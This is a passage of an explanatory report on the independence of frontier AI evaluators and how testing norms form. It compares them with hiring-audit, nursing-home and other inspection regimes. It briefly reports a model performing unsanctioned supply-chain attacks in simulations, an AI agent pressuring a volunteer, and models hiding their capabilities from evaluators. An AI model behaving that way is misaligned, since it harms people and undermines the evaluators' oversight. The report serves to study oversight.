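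METR's candour is useful, but people can disclose only the influences they notice. METR knows that it offered a silent exit, but it may not know whether a pleasant exchange with a company's staff led it to interpret ambiguous evidence more favourably. Testing this would require a second team with the same information and no continuing relationship with the companies.

Even without a veto, a company can influence an evaluator's future work. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, and a company that disliked the first report could decline to join the second. METR wants clearer standards for what companies must disclose to an assessor and to the public, which would leave less to negotiate each time.

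### A government request to withhold models

An evaluator can also lose access for reasons unrelated to its findings. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a restricted model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to American organisations only. This was the first time the company had released a model without giving it to AISI for testing, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The British government replied that AISI continued to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic.

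*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and described fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. This at first looked like the company's decision, but later that month *Politico* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.

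A senior American official gave two reasons. The government wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and it was entitled to go first "because they're American companies". The official also said this was already policy for every new frontier model. If so, the policy had not previously kept AISI out altogether. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) records that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, before its public release in early September.

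The reports came two days after both companies launched new models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, lists them as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

The White House then changed its position. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters account of a *Telegraph* story, reports that American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, attributes the change to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The reversal came 17 days after the *Politico* report but 40 days after the release of Mythos 5.1, so the gap in AISI's access to Anthropic's newest models lasted longer than 17 days.

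AISI has since published results on a newer OpenAI model. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports tests of the models with their safeguards against hacking disabled. Ordinary users cannot disable these safeguards, so OpenAI appears to have resumed close cooperation, although this does not show whether AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

None of these reports suggests that the White House acted because AISI had been too critical. AISI also continued to publish criticism during the dispute. On September 28, four days after the *Politico* report, it released its unfavourable results on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks. This counts against a simple theory that evaluators who fear losing access will withhold bad results, though it is only one case and AISI had probably done most of the work before the dispute became public.

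Delayed access could also affect AISI's choices by leaving it less time to test. If a developer leaves four weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and American agencies use the first three, AISI would have one week. This is the kind of time shortage Lipsky describes, but caused by a decision in another country. AISI would have to use fewer tasks, spend less effort on elicitation or leave some risks untested. The model might then appear safer because AISI had less time to find out what it could do.

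The episode also showed that AISI needs political support as well as goodwill from companies. If Butcher's account is right, AISI regained its position because a minister argued for it in Washington. An institute that relies on ministers for this kind of help has another relationship to protect.

### Political pressure on the American centre

CAISSI is closer to political power than AISI's American industry partners are, and journalists have reported more direct pressure on it. The two former officials who described its informal reporting line to the White House spoke anonymously to avoid repercussions for current staff, according to an Associated Press article carried by ABC News in November 2026. Such an informal arrangement is hard to assess from outside because there may be no public order stating what the White House can ask for or whether it can see findings before the centre completes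 them.

The centre had little stable leadership to resist such pressure. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has since served as acting director. An acting director with another full-time job may have less time than a permanent one to object to political requests on the staff's behalf, and less reason to start a dispute.

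Some critics fear that someone could alter the centre's test results, but there is no public evidence that anyone has. Political influence could also affect decisions that don't change any score, such as which models to test, how to word a conclusion and whether to publish it.

Outsiders can see a change in what the centre publishes. It still issues guidance on method, but by August it had stopped releasing its reports on particular AI systems, the publications most likely to embarrass a company or the administration.

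The new reporting line is hard to blame, because in November the former officials described the White House's request as recent, and by then the reports had been stopped for at least two months. The loss of two directors came earlier and could have disrupted the work without any political instruction, as could a shortage of money. The results may also have been withheld for political or security reasons. That would fit the administration's handling of its voluntary framework for testing models, which it finalised in August but did not publish, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

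If closer ties with the White House did bring the centre more money, it could hire more staff, test more thoroughly and ration its effort less. OpenAI had already asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. But a company's support for its evaluator does not prove that the evaluator is independent, and the public would gain little from more thorough tests if the results stayed private.

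The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It said in a statement that Trump had formally established a "Super Intelligence Force", had commissioned a report on risks from a council of science advisers, and would ensure that America continued to lead in the technology for the benefit of its people. The statement did not cover who decides whether the centre's findings are made public.

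## How do informal norms form before there are written rules?

An informal norm is a shared expectation, not set out in any binding text, about how evaluators work. It often begins with one awkward case. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model has cheated on a task, and no document explains how to score the run. The evaluator picks a method and reuses it next time because that is easier than reopening the question. Other evaluators read the report and copy its format. Some adopt the method without deciding to, because they use the same software or hire someone who learned to work that way. If an official body later writes guidance, it will probably ask experienced evaluators what they do, and their habits will become recommended practice.

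Frontier model testing shows parts of the path from a first case to official guidance. METR reused the rating scheme from its sabotage reviews when it judged Anthropic's claims about automated R&D. Evaluators commonly gave models live internet access in hacking tests, though no written rule required it. But nobody has traced a norm for frontier models along the whole path. The fullest accounts of how norms form come from university laboratories, employment law and New York City's rules on hiring software.

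### How a university decided what could go down the drain

In *Governing the gap*, Huising and Silbey (2011) studied safety staff over six years at an American research university they call Eastern, which had more than 500 laboratories. In 1999 the US Environmental Protection Agency inspected Eastern for five days and recorded more than 3,000 violations. The agency and the university regarded all but one as minor. The major failing was that departments had no uniform practices, so nobody could tell who was responsible for what. Eastern agreed to build a management system and hired coordinators to keep its laboratories within the law.

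The coordinators had little specific guidance. Their documents included a question about whether staff stored chemicals "appropriately" when not in use, but didn't define appropriate storage. City regulations required clear corridors but left inspectors to judge whether an obstruction was dangerous. One coordinator asked a safety specialist how many feet had to be clear, because scientists kept asking him for a number. The specialist had no number and could only advise on individual corridors. Scientists were nervous because a city inspector had recently made everyone leave a building until he considered its corridors clear enough, and such an interruption can ruin an experiment.

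Scientists also asked what they could pour down the sink, and for years specialists answered one laboratory at a time, usually without giving their reasons. One old building treated its own waste water, so scientists there could safely pour away liquids that would have been hazardous elsewhere. When they moved, they kept the habit and taught it to younger colleagues, even in buildings without the treatment that had made it safe.

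The coordinators met every week to compare what they had heard. They questioned scientists, maintenance workers and people at their former workplaces. A coordinator's spouse told them that a 10% bleach solution was strong enough to decontaminate blood. Laboratories were soaking blood in bleach for between one and 30 minutes, and the coordinators settled on 20 minutes. The university eventually put a sticker above its laboratory sinks listing 11 categories of substances that could go down the drain. Staff had to bottle everything else for collection.

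The specialists objected that no single list could suit every laboratory, and that this one would create unnecessary waste by banning liquids some buildings could handle. The coordinators accepted that the list was imperfect but thought it would improve compliance overall. Huising and Silbey call this approach "relational regulation", in which front-line staff keep practice close to the rules by learning how the organisation really works and negotiating compromises people can follow. The study covers one well-funded university that badly wanted to comply, so it can't show how often the approach succeeds elsewhere.

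An AI testing method can lose its justification the same way the pouring habit did. An evaluator who applied the "any attempt succeeds" rule from hacking tests to a medical tool would overstate how far a hospital can rely on the tool. A reader who knows the rule from hacking tests may not notice.

### When companies' own practices come to define compliance

The list above Eastern's sinks applied only at Eastern, but in employment law, habits that began inside companies have influenced the courts. The sociologists Lauren Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger (1999) described this process in *The endogeneity of legal regulation*, a study of the internal procedures that American employers set up to hear staff complaints.

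Civil rights law forbade discrimination but left employers unsure how to show that they complied. Employers and their professional advisers looked for a rational response and settled on grievance procedures that resembled a small court. The three sociologists call the reasoning behind such solutions a "rational myth", a story about what is appropriate to do that people come to accept. Courts then recognised the procedures as legitimate, which gave legal and market benefits to the employers that had them.

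Employers' lawyers kept citing grievance procedures as a defence, and courts gradually gave them more weight. Judges at first mentioned the procedures only occasionally, and later treated them as relevant but not enough to clear an employer. In 1998 the Supreme Court accepted them as part of a defence in some harassment cases. "Endogeneity" here means that the organisations a law regulates help shape what it means. The danger is that a judge may check that a procedure exists without asking whether it works, when a company can have an excellent complaints form that changes nothing for the people who use it.

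*Beyond Endogeneity* (2014) offers a different account, in which firms and regulators construct the meaning of open-ended terms together. On that view, a regulator can push back while a practice is still taking shape, without waiting for every company to adopt it. Neither work is about AI. Under New York's law on hiring software, companies, auditors and a regulator all had a chance to settle what vague terms meant for AI systems.

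### New York's bias audits

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check the tool every year for bias by race and sex. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules and can impose penalties of $500 to $1,500 a day.

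The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with it, although the employer might then face a claim under federal law.

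The formula looks exact, but auditors still have to choose which groups to include. The city's rules define the ratio by comparison with the group that has the highest rate, and also let an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Suppose 253 people apply for a job, three of them Pacific Islanders:

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Ratio if all groups count | Ratio if the smallest group is left out |
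|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 150 | 75 | 50% | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Black | 100 | 42 | 42% | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Pacific Islander | 3 | 2 | 67% | 1.00 | Not reported |

The ratio for Black applicants is well below 0.8 on one reading and above it on the other. The outcome for one person can also move the ratio across 0.8. If the tool had advanced only one Pacific Islander, white applicants would have had the highest rate and the ratio for Black applicants would have been 0.84 on both readings.

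Auditors differed on this point. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which cannot happen if the auditor divides by the highest rate. In the example, comparing Pacific Islanders with white applicants would give such a ratio (0.67 / 0.50 = 1.33).

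Missing data leaves even more room for discretion. Suppose the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women also included 25 applicants whose sex nobody recorded. If all 25 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 / 125 = 0.32 and their ratio 0.64. If the tool advanced all 25, the rate would be 65 / 125 = 0.52 and the ratio 1.04. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. When Gerchick and colleagues ran this calculation on the audits that reported how many applicants had missing data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that these applicants probably don't all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants were distributed like the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

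### Who settled the open terms

Local Law 144 applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules cover a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions based on other factors. Coverage therefore depends on how the employer uses the software. Suppose two employers buy the same product. One gives its score 40% of the weight and the interview and CV 30% each, so it must commission an audit. The other gives the interview 40% and the score 30%, so it doesn't have to commission one.

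Companies influenced this definition. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 46 public comments on the final draft of the rules. Civil society groups asked the city to remove "substantially assist" because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Software vendors and other businesses wanted to keep it, and the city did. One hiring platform proposed that employers use an internal team instead of an independent auditor. Labour organisations were poorly represented, and few comments discussed the effects on job seekers in detail.

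Groves and colleagues then interviewed 17 experts and practitioners, most of them auditors or people in related services, between July 2023 and January 2024. The preprint of *Auditing Work* covers interviews up to December 2023 and counts 16. The sample is small and some auditors declined to take part, so the interviews are better evidence of which practices existed than of how common each one was. Their descriptions of employers and vendors also come mostly from people who worked for them.

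Employers decided for themselves whether New York City's law on AI in hiring covered them, and job applicants had no formal way to challenge the decision. In NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024), the co-founder of an auditing firm described a common argument that a tool is outside the law if it does not entirely replace human judgment. That argument misreads the city's definition, which also covers a tool that leaves the final decision to a person but counts for more than any other factor. The argument was still attractive to an employer that wanted to avoid the cost of an audit.

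The meaning of "independent auditor" was just as unsettled. The law excludes anyone with a financial stake in the tool or the employer but does not specify an auditor's qualifications or duties. Groves and colleagues found people doing four different jobs, with some firms doing more than one:

- preparing a company for an audit, for example by organising its data
- conducting the audit and writing the report
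- advising the company on how to reduce bias
- certifying that someone else had conducted an audit properly

The interviewees disagreed about which of these jobs an auditor could combine. Some saw no conflict in advising a client they also audited. Two thought auditors should never give advice, and refused to call themselves auditors because they gave it. Others pointed out that American law bars accountants from selling certain other services to the companies whose books they audit. Some employers had another department of their own organisation do the audit, which they considered independent enough. No authority ruled on these questions, so each firm followed its own view.

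Software vendors had influence because they held the data. The law makes employers responsible for the audit, so employers and their auditors had to persuade vendors to cooperate, sometimes against the terms of confidentiality agreements. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get the necessary data. The same auditor noted that the city's guidance barely covered sampling, and that a dishonest firm could easily choose rows "that would give stellar results". Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the rules prohibit. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women because half the population is.

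The clearest informal norm to emerge was the use of 0.8 as a pass mark, which Local Law 144 does not mention. Nine interviewees told Groves and colleagues that they had to deal with the four-fifths rule to satisfy clients, although they thought it a flawed target. Clients had good reason to care, because a figure below 0.8 could be used against them in court. Lawyers and personnel managers who already knew the number had brought it over from an older area of law.

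Auditors also borrowed from one another. One organisation told Groves and colleagues that it followed draft criteria supplied by another organisation in the study. Gerchick and colleagues found only 11 auditing firms in their data, and three of them (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI) produced 56% of the reports. When so few firms do most of the audits, one firm's choice can become normal across the city within a year. Several employers also posted audits with identical figures, all from DCI and nearly all about HireVue tools. The rules let employers pool their data, which may explain the repetition, but readers could not tell how much of the data came from each employer.

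### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University acted as job applicants in autumn 2023 and searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the results and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the students had missed. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

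These figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer with no visible audit report on its website might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have hidden the report. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer has complied, a situation the paper calls "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample leans towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, and other parts of the job market may differ.

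The results that employers did publish were suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8, yet people in the audit industry told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that test. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. This can be rational, because a discrimination case supported by the employer's own published figures could cost far more than the maximum penalty for a year without an audit, which *Null Compliance* puts at $547,500. If many employers reason this way, the published results will mostly be the good ones, and the public record cannot show how biased the tools are.

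The results look worse in the later collection by Gerchick and colleagues, where 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding because one audit can contain dozens of ratios. Some auditors presented weak evidence as reassuring. One audit relied entirely on artificial test data and marked every result green. Another firm declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool on anything.

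### How the city responded

In Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger's account, courts turned employers' habits into law by approving them. New York's regulator mostly left employers' habits alone, which had a similar effect while it lasted. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the regulator had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

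This is a rare case in which two public bodies judged the same set of AI audits. If each of the 17 problems concerned a different company, the two bodies agreed on at most 16 of the 32, though agreement could have been higher if one company had several problems. The state's count may not be right, because its auditors called the problems potential and were looking for weaknesses in the city's work. Still, a few borderline cases can't explain the difference between the one problem the city found and the state's 17.

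The department already had written instructions that might have helped. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller found that the department did not use its "Enforcement Workbook" or consult the city's technology office before deciding whether a company had broken the rules. The department also depended on complaints from the public, but three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached it. An employer that had decided the law did not apply to it was therefore unlikely to be challenged.

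The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and promised written procedures, staff training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. DLA Piper, which advises employers, now warns them not to assume that an existing audit is good enough. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. A public body examined what companies had come to treat as compliance and rejected much of it, so the practices of the first two years may not survive. In that respect, New York has so far diverged from the history of grievance procedures.

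*Beyond Endogeneity* describes the period when the city was drafting its rules better than the period after they took effect. Officials took comments from all sides, revised the rules and changed the scoring measure from the average to the median. Once the law was in force, officials largely withdrew, and employers, vendors and auditors settled the remaining questions themselves.

### Who is writing the norms for frontier models

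Nobody has interviewed frontier-model evaluators about their norms as Groves and colleagues interviewed New York's auditors. But researchers can still ask who wrote the existing documents and who gains if they become usual practice.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, published a report on outside assessment of its members' models in August 2025. The report is presented as a description of what member companies do or have considered, "rather than prescribed standards", which it says do not exist. It divides outside assessment into three functions. Confirmation means checking the developer's own work by rerunning tests, reviewing their design or examining the argument that leads from the results to a decision. Robustness means testing the model by different methods, including deliberate attacks on its safeguards. Supplementation means providing expertise the developer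 lacks, such as knowledge of biological weapons.

Much of the advice would make assessments stricter. The Frontier Model Forum suggests rerunning tests when results are surprising or close to a danger threshold, and warns reviewers to watch for developers who treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. It also recommends a continuing exchange between reviewers and developers. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports included such an exchange, which led Anthropic to correct mistakes.

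Other parts of the Forum's document favour developers, who decide whether to bring in an assessor and do so "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". The Forum would give assessors only the minimum information they need. Developers have sound reasons to protect model weights and trade secrets, but someone has to decide what an assessor needs. Anthropic gave METR private information that changed some of METR's ratings. A developer that wanted to share less could now cite an industry document in support.

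The Forum also allows a developer's own staff to carry out an open-ended assessment if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that ran the original tests. Some New York employers used much the same argument when they audited themselves. Separate internal teams can be useful, as Anthropic's were when they criticised its pilot sabotage report, but readers will probably assume that an "independent assessment" is done by someone who does not work for the developer. The Forum leaves the funding and accreditation of assessors to future work.

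OpenAI published a shared playbook for third-party evaluations in May 2026. METR, AISI and the American centre have all examined OpenAI's models. A shared playbook could spare evaluators from negotiating the same points with every company. But if evaluators adopt one written by a company they test, they start from that company's view of what they should ask for and would have to justify asking for more.

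The international network of government institutes had no company members when it wrote its July 2026 guidance, though several of the institutes rely on companies for access to models. Its members want to be able to compare results across governments, which helps explain the emphasis on logs, shared rubrics and full reporting. The network also published a set of open questions about AI measurement, so newcomers can see which matters the members do not regard as settled. Without such a list, an evaluator could easily mistake a common habit for an agreed method.

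The network built its guidance on an American draft that was open to public comment. Open consultation is fairer than a private meeting, but New York's experience suggests that the people most affected may not take part. A university or software company can spare someone to comment on a technical document about benchmarks, but the volunteer whom an AI agent pressured during AISI's July tests probably can't spare the time.

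The White House's voluntary framework for testing frontier models was still unpublished when CBS News reported on it in September. Participating companies may know its terms, but other evaluators have to infer them from how those companies behave. Secrecy may protect security methods, and it also lets officials change the terms without explaining why. The request that companies keep new models from AISI was also informal, and the administration dropped it within weeks of the press reports.

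### The case for early norms, and the case against

Informal norms can change quickly. By October 1, AISI had changed its working practices in response to the July incident. New York took more than a year and a half to start applying Local Law 144 after passing it, and the law's main terms were still open to interpretation. A legislature could hardly have moved as fast as AISI, and it might have written a rule that suited only that summer's models.

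People also learn what a rule should contain by trying to work without one. Eastern's coordinators could not have written their list in the first week, because nobody yet knew which buildings treated their waste water. One interviewee in Groves and colleagues' study compared Local Law 144 to a first pancake, saying that the first is usually awful but that without it "none of the other pancakes would be better". Some auditors said the law had led clients to document their systems properly and encouraged ordinary staff to question how the company used AI.

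The risk is that auditors keep using the first method they try. Gerchick and colleagues could match 13 audit reports from 2023 with a successor from 2024, and almost all the successors used the same auditor and the same type of data. This may be harmless, since reusing a method makes it easier to compare one year with the next, but it also makes a poor method likely to be repeated. Some of the firms that produce the most audits under Local Law 144 have also begun to shape the next rules by proposing changes to the law's requirements. They know the problems better than most legislators do, and they would have to follow any of their proposals that were adopted.

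The evidence of industry influence in New York is stronger than the evidence of lock-in. Vendors and employers asked for a narrow definition, which was the point that mattered most to them, and the city adopted one. Employers then used it to exempt themselves. The city may have had other reasons to keep the definition, such as sparing employers who barely use their software. The evidence of industry influence is much weaker for frontier models. The Forum's report shows which practices developers would like to become normal, but nobody has shown that any evaluator changed its practice because of it.

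Influence and lock-in also reinforce each other. Companies will put up little resistance to a practice that suits them, so it has more time to spread, and an evaluator who later questions it has to explain why everyone else is wrong. Questioning it is easier if the people who started the practice recorded their reasons. Eastern's specialists knew why certain liquids could go down certain drains, but they passed on only the permission. If they had also explained that the building treated its own water, a scientist who moved next door could have worked out that the permission no longer applied.

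## Would more detailed rules make evaluators more consistent?

Eastern's list above the sinks had the usual strengths and weaknesses of a rule. Scientists could follow it without knowing anything about the plumbing, but it banned liquids that some buildings could safely handle.

### The case for rules and the case against

Two evaluators who apply the same numerical threshold to the same result should reach the same verdict. With a rule, AI developers also know in advance what will pass, and outsiders can check whether the evaluator applied it correctly. The rule gives the evaluator some protection from pressure too, because a developer can dispute a judgment that a risk is "unacceptable" more easily than it can dispute a count.

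The usual objection to detailed rules is that they rely on something easy to observe instead of what matters, so they catch some harmless cases (lawyers call this over-inclusion) and miss some dangerous ones (under-inclusion). Suppose a rule forbids the release of any model that solves more than half of 100 hacking tasks. It would block a model that solves only the 55 easiest tasks but allow one that solves 45, including all the hardest. A developer could also adjust a model until it solves only 49. Within a year or two, most new models may solve nearly all the tasks, and the rule would no longer distinguish between them.

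Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan argued in *Going by the Book* (1982) that enforcing such rules to the letter imposes burdens that don't improve safety. They thought it also makes cooperative managers resentful, so they share less information and do only what the rules require. Losing that cooperation would badly hurt most AI evaluators, because they depend on what developers choose to tell them.

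Even when a rule is clear, the verdict can depend on which inspector comes. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, give an example from a Chicago nursing home, where the regulations did not allow a man and a woman in adjoining rooms to share a toilet. An inspector found such a pair, but neither could use the toilet, and moving either would have upset them. He ignored the breach and warned the managers that a colleague might cite them for it.

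A report published by the UK government on goals-based and rules-based regulation found limited empirical work comparing the two, and noted that pure versions of either are rare. Regulators add guidelines to broad goals and exceptions to strict rules. The best evidence on consistency comes from nursing homes.

### Nursing homes in Australia and the United States

In 1987 the Australian government introduced 31 broad standards for nursing homes, such as "The dignity of residents is respected by nursing home staff". By 1986 the United States had more than 500 much narrower federal standards. In most states, inspectors checked these and the state's own regulations on the same visit, for a total of over a thousand. John and Valerie Braithwaite, of the Australian National University, at first thought nobody could apply the Australian standards consistently, and were embarrassed to show them to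 American regulators.

Researchers tested how consistently inspectors rated a sample of 50 Australian nursing homes. An experienced nurse inspected each home at the same time as the government's team of two or three, without discussing the standards with them. Both sides rated every standard "met", "action required" or "urgent action required". The reliability coefficient for a home's total score, based on ratings made before they compared notes, was 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Even on whether a home had a "homelike environment", which sounds subjective, they gave the same rating in 88% of homes.

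American studies from the 1980s found much less agreement. In Wisconsin, state and federal teams visited 20 homes about a month apart and recorded 437 deficiencies, of which 8% appeared on both teams' lists. In Tennessee, a second team followed the first after a one-day interval and cited a quarter of the regulations that the first had cited. The American teams agreed most in New York and Massachusetts, where two teams inspected 13 homes at the same time and 58% of the deficiencies appeared on both lists.

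Braithwaite and Braithwaite watched 103 inspections in the two countries and concluded that the long American list was a cause of the inconsistency. Inspectors could not check a thousand requirements in one visit, so they formed a general impression of what was wrong and then looked for a regulation to cite. One said that they used about 10% of the state regulations repeatedly and never used most of the others. Inspectors could cite the same problem under one regulation, another or both, depending on how hard they searched and how severe they wanted to be. They marked the remaining requirements as met, often without checking them. Each new regulation was meant to reduce the inspectors' discretion, but it also gave them another regulation to choose from.

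An Australian inspection team could discuss all 31 standards one by one and list the evidence for and against each. If it had no evidence on a standard, it had to collect some, because it had to explain every rating to the home's managers. The inspectors also had a shared way to settle vague words. For example, they could judge whether food was nice by whether the residents liked it, which two inspectors can agree on even if they may never agree on what nice food is.

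Detailed procedures also made the American system easier to game. Braithwaite and Braithwaite point out that if inspectors count how many residents attend activities, staff will wheel in sleeping residents to raise the number. Administrators openly told the two researchers that good paperwork would satisfy most inspectors on most requirements.

### What the nursing-home comparison leaves uncertain

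Braithwaite and Braithwaite say that their hypothesis may be wrong, since all the studies were small and flawed. Part of the gap also comes from how the studies measured agreement. The Australian figures cover every rating, including passes, while the American ones cover only the deficiencies that somebody cited. If two teams check 500 regulations, each cites 20, and ten of the citations match, they have cited 30 regulations between them, so the overlap is 10 / 30, or 33%. But they gave the same verdict on 480 of the 500, which is 96%, and Cohen's kappa is about 0.48. An American system with a low overlap might therefore score well by the Australian measure, although the 96% would overstate its consistency if neither team had checked most of the regulations they both passed.

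The two systems differed in more than the wording of their criteria. Industry, unions and consumer groups had negotiated the Australian standards together, and 93% of the country's nursing-home directors had attended a course on them. The inspectors in each comparison worked in the same state, and Braithwaite and Braithwaite suspected that inspectors from different states would agree less.

The American list was both longer and more precise than the Australian one, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of length and precision. Two other results suggest that length lowers agreement more than precision does. In Wisconsin, researchers gave pairs of nursing-home professionals a simple measure with 11 criteria and got a reliability of 0.78. The clinicians who graded chatbots for Bentley and colleagues agreed well using 30 specific items, about the same number as the Australian standards.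 Precise questions may therefore work as well as vague ones if the list is short.

Evaluators can also agree because none of them looked closely. American inspectors watched nurses hand out medicines and often found errors in 10% of cases or more, while Australian inspectors consistently missed such errors. Braithwaite and Braithwaite similarly point out that inspectors who ask only how a home manages its residents' money will agree with one another. An inspector who audits the accounts may find fraud, which lowers agreement because one verdict has become more accurate. An AI evaluator who reads the full transcripts may likewise disagree with one who looks only at the scores.

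### A checklist for restaurant inspectors

Some supporters of detailed criteria claim only that a checklist helps busy people remember what to look for. Daniel Ho, Sam Sherman and Phil Wyman tested this on food inspectors in Seattle and the surrounding King County, and the Cato Institute, an American think tank, published their summary in 2018. In 2005 the county revised its health code and put the violations it classed as critical, about half of them all, on a checklist. Inspectors still had to recall and write down the other violations, as they had done for every violation before the revision.

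The revision changed many requirements, so Ho and colleagues studied only 15 violations whose definitions stayed the same. They compared how citations changed for violations on the checklist and for those left off it. If both had risen equally, something other than the checklist would have been the cause, such as dirtier kitchens. Because some inspectors are much stricter than others, they also compared the same inspectors at the same establishments before and after the change. The data covered 95,087 inspections by 37 inspectors between 2001 and 2009.

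The checklist had no appreciable effect, and the sample was large enough to rule out even a moderate one. Making a violation more prominent had a pronounced effect, even when the violation stayed the same. Ho and colleagues infer that the benefits credited to checklists probably come from simplifying the work and focusing on the greatest risks.

The study measured how often inspectors cited violations, not whether two inspectors would cite the same ones, so it does not show that checklists fail to make inspectors agree. The inspectors had also worked under the old code, so they may have needed little reminding. Professional AI evaluators are in a similar position. They are unlikely to learn much from a form with 200 boxes, but putting the two or three most serious items at the top might change what they report.

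### Freedom to choose where to look

A rule can also fix how often an evaluator examines each company. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when inspectors in the Indian state of Gujarat lose some of their freedom to choose. The experiment covered 960 industrial plants, according to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the inspection rate for some plants, and assigned the extra visits at random.

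In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues found that the chosen plants were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards. An administrator might report that as a success, but compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose.

The regulator had been concentrating on the plants it expected to be the dirtiest. Those might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received less than one. Duflo and colleagues modeled these choices and estimated that the inspections the regulator chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

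The threefold figure comes from a simulation, so it depends on the simulation's assumptions. It also concerns only where inspectors look, not whether they judge consistently once they arrive. Still, it suggests a drawback to rules that treat every case alike. If a rule made a testing institute spend the same number of days on every new model and every category of risk, the institute would look even-handed but would spend much of its time on models that nobody had reason to worry about.

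How well this discretion works depends on what the evaluator knows. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator had poor information about pollution and could have cut emissions by monitoring better. AI evaluators may know even less about which models are dangerous, particularly if a model can hide its capabilities. That is a reason to keep some random checks, which can find dangers the institute did not suspect.

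### A number compared with a broad requirement

The same problems arise with two criteria for AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from huge amounts of text. A model that gave every correct next word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and lower perplexity means better prediction. Developers would promise not to go below each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to meet a stated milestone.

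Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that the measure would misclassify models because it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same pretraining loss, from which perplexity is calculated, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general capability scale. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but was less capable, so a limit would have stopped the weaker model first. He added that developers could easily make the figure look worse, or put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour.

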